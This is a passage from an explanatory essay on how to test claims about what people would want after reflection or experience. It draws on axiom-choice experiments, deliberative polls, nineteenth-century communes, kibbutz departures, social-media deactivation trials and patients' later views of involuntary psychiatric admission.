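The direction in which people switched suggests that the arguments had some effect. At first, people broke the principle in Allais's direction and in the opposite direction about equally often. Afterwards, 50 people broke it in Allais's direction and only 11 in the other. Nobody had argued for the opposite pattern, and most people who had shown it gave it up. People may be most willing to call a choice a mistake when they can't find a good reason for it.

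### Deciding whom to count

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's procedure had favoured the axioms. The absurd control rules might have made the axioms look better by comparison, and only people who had picked an axiom could reconsider it. In an experiment in Bonn, they offered 237 people four axioms as "choice assistants", without any control rules. Everyone later reviewed all their relevant choices together, including those that broke no axiom. Endorsement ranged from 40% to 83% across the axioms.

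They also displayed the gambles so that people could see why they might want to break an axiom. One gamble had a 20% chance of paying €30 and a 42% chance of paying €9. The other had the same chance of paying €30 but only a 38% chance of paying €9. The first is better, so the axiom of dominance requires people to choose it. But the same random number decided both gambles, and for a fifth of the numbers the second would pay €30 while the first paid nothing. People who hate seeing what they missed might therefore choose the second.

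Herweg and colleagues compared each person's choices with each axiom, which gave them 948 cases. In 59% of cases the person never broke the axiom, and in about 16% the choices were hard to interpret. The other 25% were clear violations. The researchers classed 70% of these as intentional, because the person declined to endorse the axiom at the end and kept breaking it, and 30% as mistakes, because the person ended by endorsing the axiom and obeying it.

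These proportions depended heavily on which people they counted. When they left out people who had not endorsed an axiom at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom, including from 45% to 13% for dominance.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's method leaves out the people most likely to reject an axiom. The Bonn method may count some people as rejecting an axiom when they only wanted to choose for themselves. Nielsen and Rehbeck had pointed out that someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway has little reason to let anyone apply it for them. In about 90% of the Bonn cases, people kept the same view of the axiom throughout. They may have been convinced, or they may just have wanted to finish. Herweg and colleagues reply that tiredness is unlikely to explain the whole result, because people in the intentional group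 had changed their view of the axiom more often than people in the mistake group (29% compared with 3%).

The display strongly affected violations of one axiom. When another 112 people saw the same gambles with the prizes listed in order of size, nobody chose a dominated gamble. For the other three axioms, 71% to 87% of the clear violations still counted as intentional.

### Why the answer depends on the axiom

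*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalyses Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one axiom at a time. The original counts show why separating the axioms matters. The last two columns give the share of conflicts in which people changed their gambles to fit the rule, with the number of conflicts in brackets.

| Axiom | What it requires | Changed to fit the axiom | Changed to fit its reverse |
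|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you choose A from A, B and C, choose A from A and B | 78% (63) | 14% (42) |
| Transitivity | If you prefer A to B and B to C, prefer A to C | 66% (41) | 0% (22) |
| Consistency | Make the same choice every time | 79% (52) | 43% (7) |
| Branch independence | Ignore a part that both gambles share, whatever it is | 55% (22) | 25% (8) |
| Independence | Keep your preference when both gambles are mixed with the same third one | 34% (96) | 24% (29) |
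| Dominance | Take the gamble with better chances of larger prizes | 29% (194) | 44% (16) |

When Bayle and colleagues weighted each person equally and allowed for correlation among each person's answers, they found a reliable difference between axiom and control only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. They could conclude little about consistency because hardly anyone had picked its reverse.

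Independence is closely related to the sure-thing principle, and the evidence that people want to follow it is weak. When Nielsen and Rehbeck tested it online with 500 people, participants changed their gambles to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, but they also changed them to fit its reverse, the control, in 31%. Without that control, the first figure would have looked like moderate support for independence.

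Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online test of the independence of irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans. On average, people removed 21% of their violations of this axiom and 7% of their violations of its reverse, a statistically reliable difference. Participants in the original laboratory experiment had removed far more, about 71%. In the new test, 51% of participants had agreed to follow the reversed rule, which its designers had meant to be unattractive. Many of them probably hadn't understood it or weren't paying attention.

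One explanation for the differences between axioms is that some are harder to apply. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, independence, branch independence and dominance all involved mixtures of gambles, and people may not have recognised a violation even with the rule in front of them. Another explanation is that people understood independence and rejected it. Bayle and colleagues suggest both, but either could lead someone to leave a choice unchanged. A better test would first check whether people can apply the rule to a new example.

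People who obey the rule in the end don't necessarily understand it either. In the online test of independence, people who scored below average on a set of trick questions changed their gambles to fit the axiom 36% of the time and dropped the axiom 17% of the time. Those who scored above average did each about equally often. If careful thought led people to the axiom, we would expect the higher scorers to favour it more than the lower scorers.

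Economists can therefore reasonably say that many people regard some of their own violations, such as breaches of transitivity, as mistakes. But they don't have good evidence that people in general would want to obey the sure-thing principle if they thought about it.

### Rules for a fair test

These experiments suggest how to test a claim about reflection in other settings. Suppose some workers at the warehouse agreed before the vote that having company at work mattered more to them than a small pay rise, but then voted for the 4% rise. The claimant says they voted against what they really want.

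Before they vote again, the workers should hear the best case for each side, as they did the first time. This guards against one-sided persuasion, which could have won people over to either view at Osnabrück. A separate group should vote again without hearing any arguments, to show how many people change their vote anyway.

The judge should also include a control principle that people ought to reject, such as "choose whichever option would please your colleagues least". If workers change their votes to fit the control as readily as to fit the claimant's principle, they may be confused or trying to please whoever runs the test. Giving the control principle to different workers addresses Herweg and colleagues' worry about absurd controls.

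Anyone who sees a conflict between their vote and their principle must be free to revise either, both or neither. A worker may realise that he said company mattered more because it sounded better than saying he needed the money. If the form lets him change only his vote, the claimant has assumed that the principle was right instead of showing it. The count should include workers who never accepted the principle, with their results reported separately so that readers can see how much they affect the total.

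Finally, the judge should ask again after several weeks, without repeating the arguments. This guards against changes people made only because a speaker was persuasive, or because they were embarrassed at being inconsistent or wanted to go home. Each of the four recent experiments on the axioms took place in one sitting of 15 to 90 minutes, so none shows that people kept to their revised choices. When the workers answer again, their votes matter more than their explanations, since people can be wrong about why they changed their minds.

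### Reflecting in groups

Workers usually discuss a vote like this, and many of the things people want are arrangements they have to share. In 1988 the American political scientist James Fishkin proposed deliberative polling, a way to study what the public would think after discussion. The organisers survey a random sample of people and invite them to meet for a day or more. They send participants a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups with a moderator, question experts who disagree, and then answer the survey again. A control group answers both surveys without attending, which shows how much opinion changed for other reasons, such as events in the news.

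In September 2019, America in One Room brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. More than 800 others served as a control group. Before the event, 79% of participating Republicans thought undocumented immigrants should have to return home before applying to live in the United States, compared with 40% afterwards. Fishkin and his colleagues reported that the two parties moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most, and that participants came to dislike the other party less. A follow-up about a year later found that participants voted differently from the control group. This shows the weekend had some lasting effect, though a vote for a candidate is little evidence of whether someone still holds a revised opinion on immigration.

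Critics object that the organisers shape the result, because they choose the questions, write the briefing, select the experts and train the moderators. Even an honest briefing may push opinion in a particular direction. If it gives arguments for and against every proposal, strong supporters will mostly learn new objections and strong opponents new points in favour. Both may then move towards the middle, much as people at Osnabrück moved in both directions when each side read the other's argument.

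The choice of participants matters too. In a 2005 experiment in Colorado, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs discuss three political questions in separate groups. The liberals generally became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. Fishkin's participants had a briefing, a moderator and people in the room who disagreed with them. Anyone who claims to know what people would want "after discussion" therefore has to say who would take part and what they would read.

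Organisers of deliberative polls usually ask a committee with members from opposing sides to approve the briefing. This helps with known disagreements, but a view that nobody on the committee holds may still be left out. A stronger check would have rival organisations write separate briefings and give each participant one of them at random. If both groups reached similar conclusions, we could be more confident that neither briefing had produced the result.

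An experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, divided participants in a similar way to measure the effect of the discussion itself. Half discussed the expansion of the local airport first, and half began with a proposal for towns to share tax revenue. Comparing the two halves partway through showed that discussion had changed opinions only slightly on the airport, which people already knew about, and much more on revenue sharing, which few had considered. Many participants probably had no settled view on revenue sharing before the meeting and may have formed one during the discussion. If so, a claimant can't say that it was what they had really wanted all along.

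## Letting people try the proposal and leave

Someone who claims that people would want his arrangement once they knew what it was like can let some of them live in it, leave them free to go, and count how many stay. People can learn a good deal about a tax proposal from a weekend of discussion, but they can't learn that way how they would feel about a commune after a winter of shared meals.

### Mill's competent judges

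In *Utilitarianism* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed a test based on experience. He wrote that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or nearly all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, provided that they don't prefer it out of duty. If these competent judges disagree, the majority decides. Mill expected them to rank the pleasures of thought and imagination above those of the body.

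But many people who have enjoyed both poetry and whisky choose whisky. Mill replied that such people had usually lost the capacity for the higher pleasure first, because their work or company gave them no chance to exercise it. That surely happens, but if choosing whisky is the only sign that a man has lost the capacity, no choice can count against Mill's ranking. A fairer test would be to find out whether the man can still enjoy a poem before asking him which he prefers.

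In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill applied the idea to whole ways of life. He wanted society to allow "different experiments of living" as long as they did not injure others. He wrote that "the worth of different modes of life should be proved practically" (quoted in Lee, 2003, *Experiments in Living*).

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1991 that Mill's own life was such an experiment. His father had brought him up on Bentham's doctrine, which ranks pleasures only by quantity. In 1826, aged 20, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about at once. He realised he would not, and fell into a long depression. Bentham's theory offered him no remedy, but he found some relief in Wordsworth's poetry. Bentham's view therefore failed both parts of Anderson's criterion, which Schliesser (2024) quotes in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments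 in Living*: a view of the good must be compelling to the person who lives by it, and must help her explain and resolve her crisis.

This is evidence from one life, and Mill might have become depressed under any doctrine if his father had worked him as hard. But he grew up believing Bentham's theory and wanted it to be true, so his verdict deserves more weight than an opponent's.

Owen had already called New Lanark an experiment, and claimed that it proved principles valid for all times and people. Schliesser points out that Owen published neither his protocols nor his data. Owen's school also taught the villagers' children the principles he was testing.

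### Communities that compete for members

The American philosopher Robert Nozick described a freer version of the test in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asks readers to imagine that they can create any world they like, but that everyone in it can create another and move there. If you create a world in which everybody serves you, the others will soon leave, because a world keeps its members only if they can't find better terms elsewhere.

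Nozick proposed a framework in which people may found any kind of community and try to persuade others to join, but may not force them. He thought people differed too much for one community to suit everybody. Over time, communities that people disliked would lose members and have to change or close. He called this process a filter and contrasted it with designing the best society in advance.

A claimant can use the filter to test his claim by predicting who will join his community and who will still be there in five years. Nozick recognised that in the real world, unlike in his model, moving is expensive, people know little about the alternatives, and a community may try to keep its members ignorant of them. Members may therefore stay in a bad community, and a good one may also close for lack of money.

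### New Harmony and the phalanxes

Nineteenth-century America was fairly close to Nozick's framework, because land was cheap and people could usually leave. *The Success of American Communes* notes that secular socialists founded communes to show that communal life was superior, whereas religious sects mainly wanted to live holier lives. So the secular communes are the better test of claims like Owen's and Fourier's.

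In 1825, Owen bought the town of New Harmony, Indiana, from the Harmonists, a German sect. He invited almost anyone to join, and about 800 people soon did. He planned a preparatory period of up to three years, but spent much of the first year away. In early 1826, after about nine months, the members adopted a constitution that gave them equal rights and common property. They quarrelled over work, government and religion, split into smaller communities, and reorganised several times. The experiment had ended by mid-1827 and cost Owen most of his fortune.

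Owen said it had been too early to unite strangers whom nobody had educated for the purpose. His son Robert Dale Owen blamed the open invitation, which had attracted idlers and a few swindlers as well as enthusiasts. Josiah Warren, a member who later became an anarchist, thought the common property was to blame, because disagreements grew as the community demanded more conformity. If Owen's son was right, a community that chose its members carefully could have kept the same rules and survived. Owen's explanation implies that longer training would have helped, while Warren's implies that neither change would have been enough.

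The land and buildings probably weren't the main problem, because the Harmonists had prospered there. They went back to Pennsylvania, and Catholic Answers' *Communistic Societies in the United States* reports that they once had a thousand members and still had nine in 1900. But they shared a faith, a language and a leader, so their success doesn't show that Owen's recruits could have done the same.

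Albert Brisbane brought Fourier's ideas to a large American audience by promoting them in the *New York Tribune* from 1842. His readers and other enthusiasts founded about thirty phalanxes, most of which closed within three years. Brook Farm in Massachusetts adopted Fourier's system in 1844, lost its unfinished main building to a fire in 1846, and closed the next year. The North American Phalanx in New Jersey, which opened in 1843, lasted about twelve years. After a fire destroyed its mill in 1854, the *Tribune*'s editor, Horace Greeley, offered a loan to rebuild, but the members chose to dissolve the community.

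In a comparison of 200 American communes published in 2000, the anthropologist Richard Sosis found that 39% of the religious ones were still running after twenty years, compared with 6% of the secular ones. In 2003, Sosis and Eric Bressler counted the demands that 83 nineteenth-century communes, 30 of them religious, made of their members. Examples in Patheos' *Why religious communes succeed and secular ones fail* (2009) include giving up certain foods, abstaining from sex and cutting ties with outsiders. Sosis and Bressler found that religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but they found no such pattern among the secular ones.

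Strict rules may have kept out people who weren't committed, but they may also have made it harder to leave, since someone who has cut ties with outsiders has nowhere to go. Religion may matter less today. *Where Have All the Communes Gone*, by Bader, Mencken and Parker, studied 454 modern American communes and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival after controlling for other factors. A commune's population, its age and whether it owned its land did.

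A commune can also last a long time without succeeding. The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter counted a commune as successful if it lasted 25 years. Rubin and his colleagues (2019) cite critics who objected that this ignored why people had joined and whether the commune was achieving what they wanted. A commune that trains young people for two years and then closes may have satisfied its members better than a long-lived one they are afraid to leave.

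### Excuses and explanations

Fourier had asked for at least 800 people in a phalanx, but the American ones were much smaller and usually short of money. Brisbane could therefore say that nobody had tried a real phalanx. Fourier had also disowned a colony that his French followers began in the early 1830s.

A failed trial is weaker evidence against a theory if the trial was likely to fail even if the theory was right. Suppose we give Fourier's theory a 30% chance of being right, and assume that any phalanx would fail if it was wrong. If a small, poor phalanx would fail nine times in ten even if the theory was right, one failure lowers that chance only to about 28%. But if a large, well-funded phalanx would fail only three times in ten if the theory was right, its failure lowers the chance to about 11%.

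If a small phalanx had a one-in-ten chance of success, Fourier's followers could reasonably excuse a single failure, but they ought to have told the settlers those odds before taking their savings. Thirty failures are harder to excuse. At those odds, thirty independent phalanxes would all fail only about 4% of the time. These phalanxes were not independent, though, because most had the same shortage of people and money.

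Money problems can't be the whole explanation, because the Wisconsin Phalanx, founded in 1844, was solvent when its members dissolved it in 1850. They had argued over whether to live in one large building or in separate homes. That dispute is some evidence against Fourier's prediction that people would come to dislike the family household.

Owen's complaint about his recruits was awkward too, because he had claimed that the proper means could give any community any character. He could reply that adults take longer to train than children, but then he should have said how long they would take. Before New Harmony opened, he could have written down:

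- how many farmers and craftsmen it needed;
- how much money it needed;
- how long the preparation had to last;
- how many members should want to stay after three years.

When the members then cut the preparation to nine months, anyone could have seen that the trial no longer met his conditions. If the trial had met all of them and people had still left, he could not have blamed the recruits.

A founder can't foresee everything, and he may learn from a failure that he overlooked a necessary condition. He should then predict that a colony that meets the new condition will succeed, and start one to find out. If the second colony meets the condition and also fails, adding a third condition starts to look like an excuse.

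### Who left the kibbutzim

The Israeli kibbutzim are a much larger trial, and their members could leave. They began in 1910 as voluntary farming communities whose members owned property in common and shared income equally. By 1995, they had 120,000 members. Censuses covered 1,577 members who were aged 21 to 54 in 1983. By 1995, 343 of them, just over a fifth, had left their kibbutz, a lower rate than in other rural areas. More educated and skilled members were more likely to leave.

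It is tempting to conclude that most members wanted equality and that the able minority didn't. Abramitzky (2007), in *The Limits of Equality*, shows why this doesn't follow. In his model, people join before they know whether they will be high or low earners. If half the members turn out to be high earners, a high earner stays under equal sharing when

K ≥ H − (H + L)/2

where H and L are what high and low earners could make outside, and K is each member's share of the common wealth. If H is 10 and L is 6, equal sharing of earnings gives everyone 8, so the high earner stays only if the common wealth adds at least 2. She loses that share if she goes. Two kibbutzim could therefore have members with identical wishes, and yet the rich one would keep its engineers and the poor one would lose them.

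Abramitzky tested the model using a debt crisis in the 1980s. How badly each kibbutz suffered depended largely on luck, such as when it had taken out its loans. He found that wealthier kibbutzim lost fewer members and were more likely to keep equal sharing. A one-standard-deviation increase in wealth raised the probability of full equal sharing from about 14% to 26%. Kibbutzim with a stronger socialist ideology were also more likely to keep equal sharing, but ideology explained less of the variation than wealth did and had little effect on who left.

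An engineer who leaves at 35 may still have wanted equal sharing when she was 20, because it protected her in case she fell ill or turned out to lack talent. Her departure shows what she wants now that she knows her prospects.

The changes that members make when they stay are often more informative than departures. Someone who leaves rejects the whole arrangement, so we may not know which part made them go. Kibbutz children originally slept in separate children's houses, but members later borrowed heavily to enlarge their apartments and bring the children home. By 2004, only about 15% of kibbutzim still shared income fully, while most let members keep part of their earnings and provided a safety net. Many members evidently wanted a close community without equal pay or children's houses.

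### Paying people to leave Facebook

People chose whether to join a commune, so those who joined probably differed from those who didn't. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by randomly assigning people to try something or carry on as before. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) did this with Facebook before the 2018 American midterm elections.

The researchers recruited 2,743 users and asked each for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their account for four weeks. Participants knew they would get a deal only if the researchers' offer was at least as high as their answer. This gave them a reason to be honest, because asking too much could lose them a deal they wanted and asking too little could commit them to one they didn't. The median answer was about $100. The researchers took the 61% who asked for less than $102, randomly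 chose some of them to receive $102 for staying off, and checked that their accounts stayed inactive.

People who left Facebook gained about an hour a day. They spent more time with friends and family, but also more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. Their well-being improved slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations. After the experiment, they used Facebook about 23% less than the control group.

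The researchers also asked people again how much they would want to be paid for another four weeks without Facebook. Deactivation lowered that price by up to 14%, which is the direction we would expect if people overestimate how much they want Facebook. But they still wanted substantial payments, so a claim that users would happily give it up once they had lived without it would have been mostly wrong.

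Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) reported two later, much larger trials in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, both run before the 2020 American election. Participants who stayed off the platform for six weeks felt slightly better than those who stayed off for one, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. More than 35,000 people took part, according to Northeastern University's *Taking a break from Facebook and Instagram can boost emotional well-being*. Northeastern Global News mentions that participants rated their own feelings and that dropout rates differed between the two groups. These results concern how people felt, so they are only indirect evidence of what people wanted.

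In May 2026, a British government trial restricted social media for teenagers in 309 households. eMarketer's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs* describes three versions: a daily limit of 15 minutes per app, a night-time curfew, and removing the apps. All three groups reported better sleep and concentration, though many teenagers felt cut off from their friends. The teenagers may have told the researchers what their parents hoped to hear, and a month is too short to show whether they would keep to the restrictions by choice.

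### How a trial can mislead

Volunteers are likely to be people who expect the change to suit them. In *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, participants chose whether to give up social media for a week, and 295 of the 373 who had completed the first assessments did. The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025) reports that several psychologists thought this limited the results' value. Even the randomised Facebook experiment left out the 39% who had asked for the most money. Similarly, Abramitzky's *Testing Self-Selection in Migration* found that people who joined kibbutzim had earned less beforehand than people who didn't, so they had more to gain from sharing. A claimant can check for this problem by comparing keen participants with reluctant ones. If only the keen ones want to continue, he has learned little about everybody else.

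Members may also stay because they can't afford to leave. Abramitzky told Stanford Magazine that when you leave a kibbutz, you "can take your brain with you, but you can't take your house". If departures rise as soon as leaving becomes cheaper, many of those who stayed earlier were probably reluctant to stay. A fair trial would therefore return people's savings if they left and, where possible, keep their old jobs open.

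Children born into a community did not choose it. On the kibbutzim, they were less committed to socialism than the founders, and for many years the community discouraged them from taking the school-leaving exam required for university. Most members who left did so between the ages of 20 and 40. To find out what the children wanted, we would have to look at what they did as adults, after they had seen other ways of life and could afford to choose one, rather than count them as satisfied members at 12.

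A trial can also change what people want. Marginal Revolution's *The Capitalist Kibbutz* (2022) quotes research that found members became more favourable to free-market labour policies after their kibbutzim introduced unequal pay. Older and less educated members supported the reform too, though they stood to lose compared with others. Members may have seen that the reform improved the economy and made people work harder, or got used to it.

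Elster's way of telling learning from habit would work at the warehouse. Half the workers would try the teams for three months while the other half received the 4% rise. Then the groups would swap, and afterwards everyone would vote. The claimant would need a majority of each group to prefer the teams, not just of the group that had tried them last. Since all the voters would have experienced both options, they would be competent judges in Mill's sense, at least about a meal break.

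Some proposals are hard to test on a few people because their value depends on what everyone else does. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found this among American college students in 2023. On average, students wanted $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students stayed on it, but would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. An experiment that removed one student at a time would not have revealed the second preference. Researchers can assign whole schools at random, so that friends leave together.

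This works less well for a currency or a system of national government, because there are few countries to compare and people can't easily move between them. Owen wanted the British government to apply his principles to the whole nation. If it had done so, most people who disliked the result would have had no practical way to leave.

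## Asking people afterwards whether they were helped

People who can't leave an arrangement may still come to approve of it, and whoever imposed it often predicts that they will. Parents predict this when they make a child practise the piano, and psychiatrists predict it about involuntary patients. Such approval is called *retrospective endorsement*, meaning that a person later approves of something done against their wishes. We can test the prediction by asking these people later whether they approve.

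### The argument from later thanks

Alan Stone, an American psychiatrist, gave the idea its best-known form in 1975. He doubted that psychiatrists could predict who was dangerous, and wanted a different basis for civil commitment, the legal process for detaining people in psychiatric hospitals. He thought doctors could treat a patient against her will if they had reliably diagnosed a severe illness, she faced great distress without treatment, an effective treatment was available, the illness had impaired her ability to decide whether to accept it, and a reasonable person would accept it. Stone called this the "Thank You Theory" because the patient ought to be grateful once she recovered.

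Carter (1976), in *Justifying Paternalism*, argued more generally that the justification for a paternalistic act depends on the person's actual consent. She defined such an act as coercive interference that mainly aims to protect or promote a person's welfare. The consent could come before or after the act, and it could be enough that the person would consent if asked. Gerald Dworkin had suggested in 1972, in a passage Chwang quotes, that parents who restrict a child are betting that the child will later see the wisdom of it. Chwang defends subsequent consent, but says critics found many faults in Carter's version.

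Consent normally matters because a person can withhold it and so prevent the act. A patient who is first asked three months later can't prevent it. Being glad that something happened also isn't the same as consenting to it. If a thief steals a woman's plane ticket and the plane crashes, she may be glad she missed the flight, but she never agreed to the theft.

Anyone who intervenes must act before knowing whether the person will later consent. C. L. Ten, in a passage from The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, imagines that we stop a man from crossing an unsafe bridge and he condemns us for it. Ten thinks we acted rightly, provided we didn't know he would object, but that it would be wrong to stop him again. A doctor who detains a patient likewise has only a forecast of what the patient will say, so she needs evidence about how often such forecasts come true.

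### How many patients approve

*Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* (McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe, 2016) analysed data on 2,030 involuntary patients in ten European countries. Three months after admission, researchers asked 1,353 of them, "Today, do you find it right or wrong that you were admitted to hospital?" Patients answered on a scale from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). The researchers counted scores above 5 as approval, and 847 patients (62.6%) approved.

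The other 506 included everyone who answered exactly 5. In an earlier analysis of the same project, which also covered Slovakia, 11% of patients chose 5 and about 27% chose a lower number. Many had strong views, with 24% rating the admission 10 and 13% rating it 0.

Approval was lower among patients who had received medication by force (57.7%) than among the rest (64.6%). "Force" meant physical restraint, or strong psychological pressure from at least three members of staff. The gap remained when McLaughlin and colleagues adjusted for sex, diagnosis, symptoms and country, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how strongly they had opposed admission. Seclusion and restraint showed no clear link with approval, though staff had secluded only 84 patients.

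Approval also ranged from 46% at the Swedish site, Örebro, where only 54 patients answered, to 86% at the Italian site, Naples. Doctors in Naples are unlikely to have been that much better at knowing what their patients wanted. Differences in law, hospital practice or how people in each country tend to answer questions might contribute.

A longer study in England followed patients from 22 hospitals for a year. At 20 of these hospitals, 45% of the patients interviewed after one month thought their admission was justified, as did 50% after three months. After a year, the figure was 40% of the 396 patients researchers could still interview from all 22 hospitals. Different numbers of patients answered each time, so we can't tell how many individuals later turned against their admission. But these results don't support the idea that approval keeps growing as the crisis recedes.

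*Coercion in psychiatric care* (Shah and Basu, 2010) cites a review in which between 33% and 81% of patients looked back on their admission as justified or their treatment as beneficial. These are separate judgements, and the wording of the question can greatly affect the result. *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* (Shozi, Saloojee and Mashaphu, 2023) reports interviews with 131 South African patients as they left hospital. Of these, 61.8% said their stay had been necessary and 58% felt relieved about the admission, but only 36.6% were pleased about it. A hospital could therefore report that most of these patients approved or that most did not, depending on the question.

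### Patients who gave no answer

The European figure of 62.6% describes only the patients who answered. The other 677 of the 2,030 might have felt differently. If none of them would have approved, approval in the whole sample would be 847 out of 2,030, or 41.7%. If all of them would have, it would be 1,524 out of 2,030, or 75.1%. The true figure lies between these bounds, and we can narrow the range only by assuming something about the patients who didn't answer.

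The sample was also incomplete. Only about 48% of eligible patients joined the study, which means about 4,200 were eligible. Of those who did not join, 811 refused, 684 were too ill, and 687 had gone home or absconded. We can calculate bounds for all eligible patients, and for the English patients, in the same way.

| Group | Number of patients | Lowest possible approval | Highest possible approval |
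|---|---|---|---|
| Ten countries, answered at three months | 1,353 | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Ten countries, recruited | 2,030 | 42% | 75% |
| Ten countries, eligible | about 4,200 | 20% | 88% |
| England, answered at one year | 396 | 40% | 40% |
| England, recruited | 778 | 20% | 69% |
| England, eligible | 1,570 | 10% | 85% |

The extremes are unlikely, because 677 people would hardly all give the same answer. Among the recruited patients in the ten countries, the researchers' main finding that a majority approved holds if at least a quarter of the missing patients would have approved. That seems a fairly safe assumption. Among all eligible patients, it holds only if at least 44% of those who gave no answer would have approved, which is much less certain.

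In the earlier analysis of the European project, the patients who stayed in the study resembled the original sample in age, sex and diagnosis. This is only mildly reassuring, because patients who were alike in these ways could still have felt differently about the hospital. Someone who hated it had a good reason to avoid a researcher whom the ward staff introduced. But the missing patients need not all have been hostile, since some may have recovered, gone back to work and had no time for an interview.

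### Why approval can mislead

Some involuntary patients wanted to go to hospital all along, so an approval rate of 63% doesn't mean that 63% changed their minds. *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized* (Hustoft, Larsen and colleagues, 2022) reports that 366 of 1,232 involuntary patients in Norway, or 29.7%, said at intake that they wanted admission. Doctors may have used compulsion because they feared that a willing patient would leave the next day.

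Suppose that 30 of every 100 involuntary patients want admission from the start and still approve of it later. If 63 approve at three months, the other 33 must come from the 70 who objected, so 47% of the objectors have changed their minds. This calculation mixes figures from different countries, but an American study gave a similar result. William Gardner and colleagues found in 1999, as Shah and Basu report, that about half of the patients who at first denied needing hospital later accepted that they had needed it. Gardner and colleagues added that coerced patients did not seem grateful for the experience, even when they later decided that they had needed hospital.

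The treatment may also have caused the patient to approve of it. His approval can still count as evidence if the treatment worked by ending a delusion. A man who used to believe his neighbours were poisoning him, and no longer does, is in a better position to judge whether he needed help. But over weeks on a ward a patient learns how the staff understand his illness, and he may adopt their view because he hears no other. He may also have got used to what happened, as people with adaptive preferences do.

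Measures of recovery can make this harder to detect. Shah and Basu describe a study of patients who had lacked the capacity to make decisions about treatment. Of those who regained it, 83% approved of what the doctors had done. This result supports Stone, who had such patients in mind. However, to be judged to have capacity, a patient normally has to appreciate how a decision bears on her own situation. If she still denies that she was ill, the assessor may decide that she hasn't regained capacity, and her disapproval then isn't counted. The South African study has a related problem. Among patients with good "insight", 69% were relieved about the admission, compared with 40% of those with poor insight. But the questionnaire treated agreeing that the hospital stay had been necessary as a sign of insight, so some of this connection comes from how the researchers measured insight.

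Patients also have reasons to say what staff hope to hear. A patient may worry that if she insists the admission was an outrage, the doctors will keep her longer or detain her sooner next time. Independent interviewers reduce this pressure but don't remove it, especially for patients still on the ward, as 152 of the 1,353 European patients were.

Even when patients sincerely approve of having been detained, we don't know what they would have said if the doctors had sent them home. Perhaps 63% of detained patients approve of having been detained, and 70% would have approved of being left alone, because people often come to accept whatever happened. To learn whether detention was what they wanted, we would have to compare them with similar patients whom doctors did not detain.

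Random assignment would be hard to justify here, but chance sometimes determines which doctor a patient sees. Some doctors detain far more people than others, and patients usually can't choose who is on duty. In 2025, Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy used these differences to study the effects of detention in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Among patients whom some doctors would have detained and others would have released, detention increased the risk of death by suicide or overdose in the next three months, and the risk of being charged with a violent crime. They did not study what patients thought of being detained. Researchers could use the same method to find out whether such patients are more satisfied when a strict doctor detains them or when a lenient one lets them go.

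People sometimes appeal to later gratitude with hardly any evidence. Doctors treating young people with anorexia may have to feed them through a tube while staff hold them down. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* (Yan, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 papers on the ethics of such treatment. According to the review's summary, 13 of them made retrospective gratitude a key part of the discussion, but none of the 13 was an empirical study. Only three of the 40 papers were empirical. Many of these patients may well be grateful, but repeating the claim without new data doesn't show how many are.

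### Why disapproval can mislead

A patient who condemns an involuntary admission afterwards may still be ill when asked about it. *Involuntary hospitalization for purpose of treatment* (Linstow and Urfer-Parnas, 2025) reports interviews with nine Danish patients with schizophrenia at discharge. None thought the admission had been entirely necessary or saw it as an act of care. They said they had been angry, stressed or perfectly well, not psychotic. Their doctors would probably call this a lack of insight. But the patients also said that support at home could have prevented the admission, and they might be right about that even if they were wrong about their illness.

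Disapproval may therefore concern the hospital, the force, or something else that happened there. Katsakou and colleagues found English patients who believed that they had needed urgent treatment and that hospital had prevented further harm, but who thought a shorter voluntary stay, or less coercive help at home, might have been enough. A single scale from wrong to right cannot record both views. Such a patient might honestly answer 3 because of the force or 7 because of the help.

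How staff behave can also affect the verdict. Shah and Basu report that patients feel less coerced if they believe that the people involved cared about them, treated them with respect and let them give their side of the story. A woman detained by two hospitals for the same good reason might condemn only the one where nobody listened to her.

Reports of bad experiences are common. *Patient experiences of coercion in mental healthcare*, a 2026 review of 291 qualitative studies, found at least one negative experience in 279 (96%) of them. A study of thirty people would count if a single patient described one, so the proportion of patients who had one may be lower than 96%. Still, these reports show that an interviewer who asks only whether the admission was right in the end will miss things that patients care about.

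A better interview would take place some months after discharge, with an interviewer who has no connection to the hospital. The interviewer would ask separately whether the patient had needed help, whether it had to be in hospital, and whether anyone had to use force. They should also ask, "If you became ill in the same way again, what would you want us to do?" The answer is more useful than the patient's thanks because it can guide what happens next time.

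### Deciding before the crisis

A person who has been through a crisis can write that answer down while she is well. A *self-binding directive* is an advance instruction to treat her in a future crisis even if she then refuses. Some people call it a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while he listened to the Sirens.

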